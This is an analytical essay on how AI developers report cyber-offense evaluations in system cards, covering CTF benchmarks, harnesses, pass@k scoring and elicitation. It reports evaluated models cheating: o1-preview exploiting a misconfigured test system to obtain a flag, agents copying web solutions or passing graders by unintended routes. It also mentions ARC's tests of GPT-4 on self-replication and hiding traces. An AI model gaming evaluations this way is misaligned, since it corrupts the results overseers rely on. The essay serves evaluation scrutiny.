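# How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report cyber evaluations in their system cards

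## What a cyber score in a system card depends on

A system card is the document that an AI developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 review from a Norwegian research institute, describes such cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the makers of the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, all publish them, though under different names. Anthropic published a *Claude 3 model card* and later a Claude 3.7 "system card". Google spreads the material over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) offers "essential information" on the model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) refers readers who want more to a technical report, which it likens to an academic paper. On its frontier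 safety page, Google DeepMind puts the full results of its safety evaluations in separate reports and only summarises them in the model cards. Anthropic also keeps a page of summaries, but it refers readers to the system card for the complete public results. System cards can be long; Willison (2025), in *System Card*, a post on his software blog, counted 120 pages in the one for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

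A system card usually has a section on cyber ability, meaning how well the model can attack computer systems. The developer uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level at which the developer's own safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Most of the results are percentages, which depend on much more than the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a joint testing exercise with institutes from other countries. It repeated a lesson from earlier rounds, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

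Outsiders can seldom rerun a test to check its score, so they usually have to rely on the developer's description of the test. Simula found that several of the strongest results in Anthropic's card depend on internal testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use, and that the same is true across the industry.

### A challenge, and one attempt at it

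The basic test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, which comes from competitions for human hackers. The solver gets a deliberately vulnerable program or system and must break into it to recover a hidden string of characters, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) gathered 40 professional-level challenges from four competitions into a public benchmark, which Anthropic later used in its cards. The challenges cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous tasks. The fastest human team took 2 minutes to solve the easiest challenge and 24 hours and 54 minutes to solve the hardest.

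In one of the 40 tasks, a server hosts a login page. The model receives the server's address, a copy of the site's files and a sentence stating the goal. The copy contains a dummy flag and only the server holds the real one, so the model can't find it just by reading the files.

A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness to attack anything. A harness, also called a scaffold, is software that passes the task to the model, runs the commands the model writes and returns the output. In Cybench, the harness first sends a prompt with the task description, the file names and the server address. The model replies with some reasoning and one command. The harness runs that command on a Linux machine with security tools installed and sends back the output, and the model then writes its next command. The loop ends when the model submits an answer, which the harness compares with the stored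 flag, or when the model reaches a limit. Cybench set the limit at 15 rounds and let the model see only the first prompt and the last three exchanges.

Each challenge is scored 1 or 0, so a model that was one command short of the flag scores the same as one that never found the weakness. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving partial credit by splitting each challenge into smaller questions, which changed the models' ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the whole challenges and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10%, but on the smaller questions o1-preview scored 46.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.9%.

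Even a perfect record on such challenges would not show that a model can plan and run a whole campaign. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, cautions that CTFs test "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills" rather than this ability.

### Ten conditions behind a score

To interpret a cyber score a reader needs to know ten things about the test.

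| Condition | How it can move the score |
|---|---|
| Task set and exclusions | Easy challenges raise the score, and so does leaving out challenges that the model would have failed. |
| Harness | A harness that truncates output or drops early steps from memory can make an able model fail. |
| Tool list | Without the usual security software, the model must write its own or do without. |
| Internet access | The model can look up documentation, as an attacker would, but also published solutions. |
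| Step limit and token budget | An attempt that hits the limit counts as a failure even if the next command would have worked. |
| Number of attempts | The chance of at least one success rises with every further attempt. |
| Scoring rule | Accepting any recovered flag gives a higher score than accepting only flags won by a real exploit. |
| Checkpoint | A saved version from earlier in development may be weaker or stronger than the model on sale. |
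| Refusals removed or not | A model that declines a challenge gets a zero for it, whatever it could have done. |
| Uncertainty | In a small set, one lucky flag shifts the percentage by several points. |

Leaving challenges out of an evaluation is often harmless. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) dropped 10 of the 100 challenges in a high-school set because they were unsolvable, which put no model at a disadvantage. Exclusions are harder to judge when a model could have attempted the missing challenges. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications, because it had trouble porting the rest to its own infrastructure. If a model solved 30 of those 34 tasks (88%), its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 75% to 90%. Readers can at least work out this range because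 OpenAI reported how many tasks it ran.

A model's cyber score depends heavily on its harness and tools. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), a new harness raised the number of solved challenges from 39 to 73 out of 100. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), a literature survey, reports a larger gain from a harness than from one model generation to the next. However, more capable tools do not always help. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models they tested a fuller terminal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved slightly and GPT-4o got worse.

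The work of finding the set-up that brings out a model's full ability is called elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques:

- prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break the task into parts
- tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet
- several candidate answers, from which the tester picks the best
- a harness that guides the model through rounds of refinement
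- several copies of the model that criticise one another

According to research the institute cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Details of the harness also matter. Wei and colleagues, for example, deleted a tool that let the model give up.

Attackers can do this work as well. Wei and colleagues found that an adversary with eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor and no outside help could raise an open model's success on the high-school challenges by more than 40% relative to the baseline. A low score therefore proves only that the model failed in this set-up, whereas a high score, if legitimately obtained, proves that the model has the ability. How far a low score should reassure anyone depends on how hard the developer tried to elicit that ability, which readers can't judge if the card doesn't describe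 elicitation.

#### Internet access and the honest flag

Competitors publish write-ups of the challenges they have solved, often including the flag, and a model with internet access can find them. This contamination by web search differs from the better-known contamination of training data, in which the model has seen the answers before the test. Using a benchmark newer than the model rules out contaminated training data but doesn't prevent the model from finding answers online.

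CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test logs for such cases in late 2025. Among the 40 Cybench challenges, it found three in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had succeeded by using a solution from the web, one in which o3 had, and none for the other models whose logs it searched. If GPT-5's three successes all depended on those solutions, they added 7.5 percentage points to its score. The two models were among the most capable that CAISI had tested, so the problem may well grow as models improve. Cutting off web access does not fully solve it, because agents also found a Cybench flag that CAISI had left in a configuration file by mistake.

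UK AISI deliberately gives models internet access during tests because a capable human attacker would have it. Removing access may understate the threat, but leaving it on may overstate a model's skill if the model finds answers online. In the GPT-5.2-Codex card, OpenAI describes allowing internet access in a biology test while blocking sites known to carry answers, running a classifier over the logs to flag cheating, and having people review what it flags.

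Web search is one of several routes to a flag that the designer did not intend. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), a study of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges, describes others. The model may read a flag that someone left exposed, recall a public solution from training, or guess. Most scoring treats all of these routes alike. In CAISI's logs, agents constantly guessed at Cybench flags but never succeeded. On CVE-Bench, agents passed the grader's check by producing the required effect on the target server without using the flaw the task was meant to test. UK AISI reports that every model it has checked for cheating tried to cheat.

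Some unintended solutions are legitimate. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first OpenAI model to complete one scenario in the company's emulated network, using an attack path that the designers had not foreseen. OpenAI counted this as a pass and disclosed it. That seems right, because a real intruder can use any path that works, and finding an unforeseen path through the target network is evidence of skill in a way that copying a flag from a blog is not. But readers can only make that judgement if the developer has read the transcripts and reported what it found.

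#### Limits, refusals and small numbers

A cyber score depends partly on how long the model is allowed to work. Zhang and colleagues stopped their models after 15 rounds in 2024, while Irregular, a security firm whose results OpenAI included in the GPT-5.2-Codex card, allowed 1,000. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* concludes that a score is one point on a curve of performance against compute. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound. The institute therefore asks evaluators to state their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a short test.

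Refusals also produce false zeros. When Zhang and colleagues first tested their prompts, some models declined on ethical grounds. The researchers then told the models that they were cybersecurity experts assessing a system, after which only Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused, and rarely. Developers avoid refusals more thoroughly by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. Separate filters around a model can also block an attempt, and UK AISI has them switched off for its tests. Both methods are suitable for measuring ability, but the scores describe a system that ordinary users never get and will mislead anyone who takes them as the risk from the released product. Refusals are easy to miss in a table of results. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that revealed them, along with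 faults in the tools.

The score also depends on which checkpoint was tested. An early checkpoint's score may not be a safe minimum for later versions. Across whole model generations, UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

Scores also depend partly on chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% on Cybench by solving 7 of 40 challenges, so each challenge is worth 2.5 percentage points. Treating the 40 as a sample from a larger pool of similar challenges gives a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 32% around that score. GPT-4o scored 12.5% in the same test, and that difference of two challenges is too small to show that either model is better at hacking.

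### Many attempts and one number

A developer that runs several attempts at each challenge has to combine the results into a single score. It can report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, or pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the challenges.

The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from research on code generation. The obvious method is to run exactly k attempts and call the challenge solved if any of them worked, but the answer then varies a lot from one run of the test to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed to run a larger number of attempts, n, to count the successes, c, and to calculate for each challenge

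pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts every possible group of k attempts out of the n. The numerator counts the groups that consist entirely of failures. What remains after the subtraction is the share of groups with at least one success in them.

OpenAI gives n = 16 and k = 12 for its CTFs in the GPT-5.2-Codex card. If a model solves a challenge in only one of its 16 attempts, its pass@1 is 1/16, or 6.25%, but its pass@12 is 1 − C(15, 12)/C(16, 12) = 1 − 455/1,820 = 75%. This is 75% because a random group of 12 of the 16 attempts has a 12 in 16 chance of including the successful one.

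With two successes in sixteen attempts, pass@12 is already 95%. With five it is 100%, because only eleven attempts failed and any group of twelve must include a success. A model that succeeds five times in sixteen therefore gets the same score as one that never fails. OpenAI says it records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (its word for attempts). If that meant the twelve most favourable attempts, a single success would count as 100%.

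Chen and colleagues warn against estimating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the measured pass@1. In the example, this gives 54% instead of 75%. The expression rises more slowly as p grows, so random errors in p pull its average below the true value.

A reader also can't calculate pass@12 from an average pass@1 over a whole set of challenges. Suppose two models both have an average pass@1 of 10%. The first has a 10% chance of solving each challenge, so its pass@12 is about 72%. The second always solves one challenge in ten and never solves the others, so its pass@12 is 10%. A reader would need the results for each challenge to tell these models apart.

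The effect of repetition is strongest where a single attempt almost never works. If a model solves a challenge 2% of the time, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^k:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 12 | about 22% |
| 75 | 78% |
| 200 | 98% |

A tester who makes only 16 attempts at this challenge has a 72% chance of seeing no successes and reporting a zero, even though the model would almost always succeed at least once in 200 attempts.

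These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and varied. A model that makes the same mistake each time gains nothing from repetition. Chen and colleagues found that the best setting for randomness in the model's output depends on k. For one of their models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a developer that tunes for one measure may get a poorer result on the other.

### Which measure fits which threat

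Whether an attacker can use twelve attempts, or two hundred, depends on what happens after a failure. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that the attacker can reset from targets that keep a record of earlier attempts. With a program file on his own computer, the attacker can work on a fresh copy as often as he likes without being noticed. A login service that locks accounts after a few wrong passwords keeps a record of failed attempts, and the attacker can't reset it. For such a target, Wei and colleagues set k, the number of attempts, to 1. The attacker has to practise elsewhere, perhaps on a replica, and then succeed on his first attempt at the real target.

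Pass@k with a large k is the better guide for the resettable target. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k assumes an oracle, someone who can tell which of the k attempts succeeded. That assumption is unrealistic for a programmer who wants one suggestion from a coding assistant, but it is usually sound for a hacker, who knows at once whether he has got in. Cost is also a weak barrier. Runs at UK AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, 200 attempts cost $2,000, and a model with a 2% success rate would need an average of 50 attempts, or $500, per success.

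Pass@1 is the relevant figure for an intrusion that must work the first time. OpenAI gives this reason for reporting pass@1, over three attempts, on CVE-Bench. It wants to measure consistency, partly because of cost and partly because defenders look for repeated attempts at scale, which a consistent attacker can avoid. This reasoning holds for an attacker who has one particular victim in mind. But an attacker who will accept any victim can make one attempt at each of a thousand similar organisations. With a pass@1 of 2%, that attacker would get into about twenty of them if they do not warn one another.

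The score also depends on the step limit, because a fixed amount of computing can go into one long attempt or many short ones. Twelve attempts of 30 steps use about as many commands as one attempt of 360 steps, but the short attempts suit a problem that needs a lucky first idea, while the long one suits a problem with many stages. A card that gives the number of attempts (k) without the step limit therefore does not fully describe the budget.

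OpenAI uses three scoring rules in the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex. It reports pass@12 for the CTFs and pass@1 for CVE-Bench, and it counts a scenario in the emulated network as passed if at least one of 16 trials succeeds. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt on every task would be expected to score about 22% on the CTFs, 2% on CVE-Bench and 28% on the network scenarios.

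## The first cards: GPT-4, Claude 2 and 3, and Gemini 1.0

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the *GPT-4 System Card*, which also forms part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company hired outside security experts to try the model, and the card's cybersecurity section summarises their findings in about a page, without success rates.

The experts looked at how well GPT-4 could find and exploit software flaws, and at social engineering, which means deceiving people rather than breaking into machines. GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the source code fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It did poorly at building exploits, the programs that make use of a flaw. In social engineering, it struggled with factual tasks such as listing targets, but it wrote realistic messages once it had the right background on a target. OpenAI concluded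 that GPT-4 was no improvement on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploitation or finding a way through a network.

This tested whether the model could help a person, so some of the ten conditions don't fully apply. A conversation with an expert, for example, has no fixed number of attempts or steps. Expert testing can also show whether a model would be useful to a skilled attacker, which a CTF score does not. But OpenAI could still have reported in the cyber section how many security experts took part, how long they worked and what code they tried. It gives only a total of more than 50 experts across all subjects, from fairness to nuclear risk. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 "performed poorly" at exploits, but readers can't tell how many flaws it was tested on or how hard they were.

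OpenAI's automated tests for GPT-4 measured how likely the model was to produce forbidden content, such as hate speech and advice on self-harm. They didn't test how well it could attack a computer. For that, the card has only the experts' opinions and one worked example, in which GPT-4 reads a piece of code and lists five weaknesses in it. OpenAI warns that it cherry-picked the examples in the card, so this one shows that the model can find flaws but not how often it does.

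OpenAI also does not say which version of GPT-4 the experts' cyber findings describe. It distinguishes an early version, with minimal safeguards, from the version it launched, and the experts had access to the early version and to later ones with safeguards still in development. OpenAI trained its models to refuse malicious cyber requests, so some of the poor performance could in principle have been refusal.

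In April 2024, outside researchers reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of real vulnerabilities. OpenAI's experts could still be right, since the tasks, tools and model version may all have differed, but the card has too little detail to show which of these explains the gap.

### An agent test outside the cyber section

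The GPT-4 card does describe a harness, but in a section on risky emergent behaviour. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) early access to GPT-4 to find out whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help. Some of ARC's tasks were effectively cyber tasks, though not labelled that way, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person and hiding the model's traces on a server.

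ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money and access to a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at these tasks.

OpenAI is much more open about the limits of this test than about those of the cyber test. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it did not have the released version, which had a longer context window and solved problems better. OpenAI therefore writes that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reach a reliable judgement. The same caution seems to apply to the cyber findings if the security experts also worked with earlier versions.

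### Claude 2 and Gemini 1.0

Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023. In its policy statement *Model reporting and information sharing*, Anthropic describes model cards as a way to share a model's purpose, limitations, training data and performance, and cites the Claude 2 card as an example. It promises to publish a card with every future model.

The next release, Claude 2.1, got only a two-page supplement because it was not a new base model. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* covers the model's use of long documents and its honesty, and reports no cyber test. Omitting one was reasonable for a small update, but Anthropic had doubled the context window from 100,000 to 200,000 tokens and improved the model's ability to use all of it. OpenAI had named the limited context window as one of two reasons GPT-4 was of little use in cyber operations (the other was its tendency to make things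 up). Only a new test could have shown whether the improvements made Claude 2.1 more useful for hacking.

Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), has a short passage on offensive cybersecurity. Google tested the Pro and Ultra models it offers to developers, as well as Gemini Advanced, on a range of CTF challenges with access to a Bash command line. Ultra and Gemini Advanced solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models had trouble with those that needed longer exploration and planning. Google also tested whether the models could identify security fixes and vulnerabilities in source code.

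This result is reported in words rather than numbers, as in the GPT-4 card. Unlike in that card, the model had to solve the challenges on its own, and the reader learns the type of task and one of the tools. The weakness in planning is harder to interpret, because a harness that drops early steps could also have caused it. Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 1.0 models in a March 2024 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* by Phuong and colleagues.

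### A pass mark for Claude 3

Anthropic's card for Claude 3, also from March 2024, states a cyber threshold, which the GPT-4 card does not. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to test its models regularly for catastrophic risks and assign them a risk level. The card, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, sets out what would have counted as a warning of the next level, ASL-3, and explains why the model did not reach it.

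The two cards compare as follows on the ten conditions. The entries on versions and refusals come from each company's general statements about its safety tests.

| Condition | GPT-4 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task set and exclusions | Two areas of work, no list of tasks | Six classes of task in vulnerability discovery and exploit development, no count of tasks |
| Harness | No detail | "Custom environments" |
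| Tool list | No detail | No detail |
| Internet access | No detail | No detail |
| Step limit and token budget | No detail | A 200,000-token context window, no step limit |
| Number of attempts | No detail | Five, in the pass mark |
| Scoring rule | Experts' judgement | One success in five attempts in at least two classes, and experts' judgement |
| Checkpoint | Several versions, not matched to the findings | Several versions, not matched to the findings |
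| Refusals removed or not | Experts had an early version with minimal safeguards, among others | A lower-refusal version of Opus, the largest model |
| Uncertainty | No detail | No detail |

In the discovery tasks, the model received code containing an advanced flaw and had to find and describe the flaw. In the exploit tasks, it had to write a working exploit. Anthropic sometimes obfuscated the code to make it hard to read.

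To reach the threshold, the model had to succeed at least once in five attempts in at least two of the six classes. Anthropic's security experts also had to read the successful transcripts and judge that the model had shown a security researcher's intuition.

The first half of this rule is easy to meet. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 41% chance of at least one success in five. If each class consisted of one task, and the model had that 10% success rate on all six, it would pass two or more classes about 78% of the time. The count is therefore a sensitive test, which is sensible when missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. But the verdict then depends largely on the experts, who read the transcripts to guard against lucky or meaningless successes. An outsider can't repeat that reading or check what standard they applied.

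#### The 30% result

Anthropic gives one cyber score for Claude 3, 30% on one of the vulnerability discovery tasks, but does not explain in the card how it calculated that figure. It could reflect three successes in ten attempts, partial credit, or an average over several challenges. It can't come from five pass-or-fail attempts at a single task, because the nearest possible scores are 20% and 40%.

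If 30% was the success rate of a single attempt, the model would have had an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, and it would probably have passed that class on the count. The threshold required two classes, so the model would still have missed it if it passed no others. Anthropic instead cites its advisers, who read the transcripts and did not find them concerning. It gives no scores for the other classes, so a reader can't tell whether the model failed on the count, on the experts' judgement or on both.

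The experts' two reasons were that the model had needed substantial hints and that the task assumed the attacker had already reached the difficult last step of characterising the flaw. The list of ten leaves out hints, which are an important condition because a tester who supplies part of the solution tests the model only on the rest. Claude 3 Opus made no meaningful progress in any of the evaluations without hints, but with detailed hints about the structure of the exploit, it could often write a script that was a few corrections away from working.

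The results without hints suggest that the model was of little use to a novice working alone. An expert could supply the hints himself, so the nearly working script is more relevant to the threat from experts. Anthropic deserves credit for describing both cases, which a single percentage would have hidden, but it does not report what the hints contained or how often it gave them.

#### How hard Anthropic tried

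Anthropic tested Claude 3 in several rounds, some on versions from earlier in training, and improved its elicitation as it went. The models tested included a version of Opus that refused less often and one very close to the final model, with harmlessness training. The Claude 3 card describes elicitation better than the cyber section of the GPT-4 card does, but it doesn't state which round produced the 30% or how Anthropic improved its elicitation.

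Anthropic also admits that better prompting and fine-tuning might have overcome some of the cyber failures, so the low scores are only a lower bound on capability. It builds extra margin into its thresholds to allow for imperfect elicitation. This is reasonable, but readers can't judge whether the margin was wide enough without knowing how much the scores might have risen with better elicitation.

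The autonomy tests in the same card are easier to follow. Anthropic names all five tasks, which include stealing credentials from a mock service and writing a program that spreads to undefended machines. It gave the model any tools it needed. To reach the warning level, the model had to pass at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five, and it passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. Claude 3 failed at least three tasks, so it could not have reached the level.

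Anthropic also explains where it departed from the plan. It sometimes used an easier version of a task, for example by providing a machine with the necessary processors already set up. A model that can't do the easier version can't do the full one either, but passing the easier version, as the model did on one task, doesn't show whether it could do the full one.

Anthropic sometimes ran fewer than ten attempts because the model kept failing without making progress. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and five times in a row about 59% of the time. Stopping early therefore weakens the evidence unless the transcripts show that the model was nowhere near success, which is mostly the reason Anthropic gives for stopping.

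The company was just as careful with ordinary academic tests. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it found that scores varied a lot between runs, so it averaged ten runs and shuffled the answer options each time. It also reported that even when it took the most common of 32 answers to each question, some runs scored in the low 60s and others in the mid-to-high 50s. But it gave neither the number of runs nor a range for the 30% on the cyber task.

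Such details take up little space and do not help an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states the number of challenges (172), the limit of 30 rounds and the ten attempts at each task in two short paragraphs.

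## OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4

OpenAI has largely kept the CTF test format it used in the GPT-4o card of August 2024. The model works in a copy of Linux that it controls only through typed commands, with security software available. It attempts each challenge several times, and OpenAI reports results separately for high-school, college and professional challenges. GPT-4o solved 19% of the high-school challenges, 0% of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones.

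OpenAI later ran the test on o1-preview, o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. It also tested ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for its user, and the GPT-5 family. OpenAI changed the challenges, limits and scoring over time, so the scores don't form a single series, even though the wording changes little from card to card. From mid-2025, it reported the scores only in charts. The table lists what OpenAI states in its passages on the test.

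| Model and date | Challenges | Round limit | Attempts at each | High school / college / professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 172 | 30 | 10 | 19% / 0% / 1% |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Over 100 | 60 | 12 | 43% / 0% / 7.3% (final model) |
| o1, December 2024 | Over 100 | 60 | 12 | 46% / 13% / 13% |
| o3, April 2025 | Over 100, all public | None given | 16, scored as pass@12 | 89% / 68% / 59% |
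| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Over 100, from a new and harder set | None given | 16, scored as pass@12 | Chart only |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Over 100, all public | None given | 16, scored as pass@12 | Chart only |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | No count, all public | None given | 16, scored as pass@12 | Professional only, in a chart |

### Three sets of scores for o1-preview

For the *o1 System Card* of September 2024, which covered o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, OpenAI raised the limit from 30 rounds to 60 and the number of attempts from 10 to 12. The two extra attempts make little difference. At a 2% success rate per attempt, they raise the chance of at least one success from 18% to 22%. Doubling the rounds could matter more, since it lets the model recover from a bad start. OpenAI included GPT-4o with the new models in its pass@12 chart, which is a fairer comparison than comparing results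 across the two cards.

OpenAI said it chose challenges that had a working environment and required "non-trivial exploitation", which meant chaining at least two steps and not copying a textbook example. An in-house expert judged this manually. The company waived the exploitation rule for the high-school challenges but did not use them in any risk evaluation, so their percentage, the highest of the three, did not affect its verdict.

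The rule describes the solution the expert had in mind, which may not be the easiest one. OpenAI reports that most of its two models' solutions were shortcuts the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one case, a simple trick solved a challenge designed to need an advanced technique. These solves are legitimate, but solving a "professional level" challenge does not necessarily show professional-level skill.

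The September card has two sets of scores for o1-preview, one for a near-final version and one for the final model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published in December, covers the full o1 model and adds a third set.

| o1-preview | High school | College | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-final version, September card | 26.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Final version, September card | 43.0% | 0% | 7.3% |
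| December card | 50% | 25% | 16% |

The first gap comes from testing different checkpoints. The score on professional-level challenges almost tripled between the near-final and final versions, and the final model roughly matched a version without safety training. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results, because the near-final score alone would have badly understated the released model's ability.

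OpenAI explains the gap between September and December in one sentence, which says the results "differ slightly" from the earlier ones because of "updated evaluation methodology". A rise from 0% to 25% is not slight, and OpenAI does not describe the update. It states the same conditions in both cards: over a hundred challenges in five categories, the same selection rules, the same type of Linux system, 60 rounds and 12 attempts. The change must therefore be in something OpenAI left out, such as the list of challenges, the prompt, the harness or the way it counted successes.

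Luck is an unlikely explanation. If o1-preview's true pass@12 on the college challenges had been 25% all along, its chance of solving none of them in September would have been at most 0.75ⁿ for n challenges, or about 6% with ten and 0.3% with twenty. OpenAI doesn't give the number of college challenges, but in September it described the professional group as "much larger" and gave this as one reason why its models did better at professional level than at college level. In December o1-preview did better at college level than at professional level, which again suggests that the challenges or their set-up had changed.

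Repairs to faulty challenges could account for some of the rise. In September OpenAI described an attempt in which a challenge's target failed to start because of a bug in the test system. The model, a version of o1-preview without safety training, found a misconfigured part of that system and used it to restart the challenge in a way that revealed the flag. OpenAI called this reward hacking, meaning that the model reached the goal by an unintended route. It did not state whether the flag counted towards the score. In December it reported that it had not seen o1 do this on its cyber tasks. If OpenAI fixed a number of broken challenges in between, models could have solved them properly for the first time. This is a guess, because OpenAI did not state in the card whether it had made such repairs.

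o1 scored below o1-preview's restated results at all three levels. OpenAI attributes this largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions, so the test partly measures how well a model works with the harness. As with o1-preview, OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1, but this time it gave no second set of scores for the final one. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi argued that the card's tests were largely not of o1. He asked OpenAI which parts applied to the full model and had no substantive reply two days later. Given how much o1-preview's scores changed between its last two versions, o1's 13% at professional level may be a poor guide to the model that customers received.

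### o3 and the missing round limit

OpenAI (2025) published its next major set of results in April 2025, in the system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Of the professional-level challenges, o3 solved 59%, more than four times o1's share, and o4-mini solved 41%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better tool use and an "ability to make use of long rollouts", but the card's description of the CTFs no longer gives the round limit.

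If o3 had 60 rounds, as o1 did, the whole improvement came from the model, assuming nothing else changed. If it had several hundred, some of the improvement came from the extra rounds, and o1 might have done better with the same number. Readers can't separate the two effects, though knowing o3's round limit would have been enough to do so.

OpenAI also now states that all the challenges are public, that it runs 16 attempts at each and that the reported results exclude web browsing. It says it calculates 95% confidence intervals by resampling the attempts at each problem, and warns that this method can understate the uncertainty because it leaves out most of the variation between problems. But OpenAI describes these intervals for pass@1, whereas the CTF scores are pass@12, and it gives no margins of error in the text for the o3 and o4-mini percentages.

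#### The best set of rollouts

OpenAI scores the 16 attempts as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". It uses this phrase for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 but doesn't explain it in the passages on the test.

If the phrase refers to the twelve most favourable of the 16 attempts, choosing them inflates the score only slightly. For example, if the model solved a tenth of the challenges exactly once in 16 attempts, counting each of those challenges as 100% instead of 75% would add 2.5 percentage points to the total.

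A "set" might also be a full run of the test. OpenAI may have made 16 attempts with each of several prompts or harnesses and reported the run with the highest total. This is a defensible form of elicitation, because an attacker would also settle on the set-up that worked best, but the highest total would partly reflect luck. If 20 out of 100 challenges were borderline, each with an even chance of counting as solved in any run, the best of five runs with equally good set-ups would score two to three points above the average run.

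The effect is much larger if the tester chooses the best run separately for each challenge. With five runs of 16 attempts, a challenge that the model solves 2% of the time would contribute about 64% on average instead of 22%, because the model in effect gets 80 attempts. OpenAI gives no sign that it does this. None of these readings would explain the whole jump from o1 to o3, but comparing o3 with another developer's model requires knowing which one is right.

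#### Why OpenAI leaves out browsing

OpenAI plots only results from runs without browsing, so that the model can't look up published solutions. It refers readers to its system card for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, for a longer discussion of this kind of contamination.

A biology test in the same cards shows that contamination can change a conclusion. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that only one model, a version of o3 with browsing and without refusals, beat the median human expert's score of 42% on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave that o3 result as 43% and replaced it with a lower one, after what the company calls "further decontamination efforts". With the correction, no model beat the median expert.

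Even without a browser, a model may remember solutions it saw in training, particularly when the challenges are public. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI focused on results without browsing, so the CTF scores describe the model without one of the product's main features. Publishing both scores, with a count of the flags that the model had looked up, would have been more informative. OpenAI doesn't mention browsing in its CTF passages for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so readers have to assume that the rule against it still applies.

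### Why GPT-5 seemed to fall behind o3

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) illustrates its models' rapid progress with two CTF results. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, scored 76% in November. Axios repeated both figures in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI's post omits which set of challenges was used, their level and the number of attempts allowed. Without these details, a reader who compared GPT-5's score with the 59% that o3 scored in April would conclude that GPT-5 was less than half as good at hacking as a model four months older.

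The ChatGPT agent card explains that OpenAI rebuilt the set after testing o3. It added more recent challenges, balanced the types across the difficulty levels and removed tasks that were trivial or tested nothing useful. The card warns that scores are "not directly comparable to previous system cards" because models perform "roughly 30–50% lower" on the new set. OpenAI then ran o3 and o4-mini again on the new challenges.

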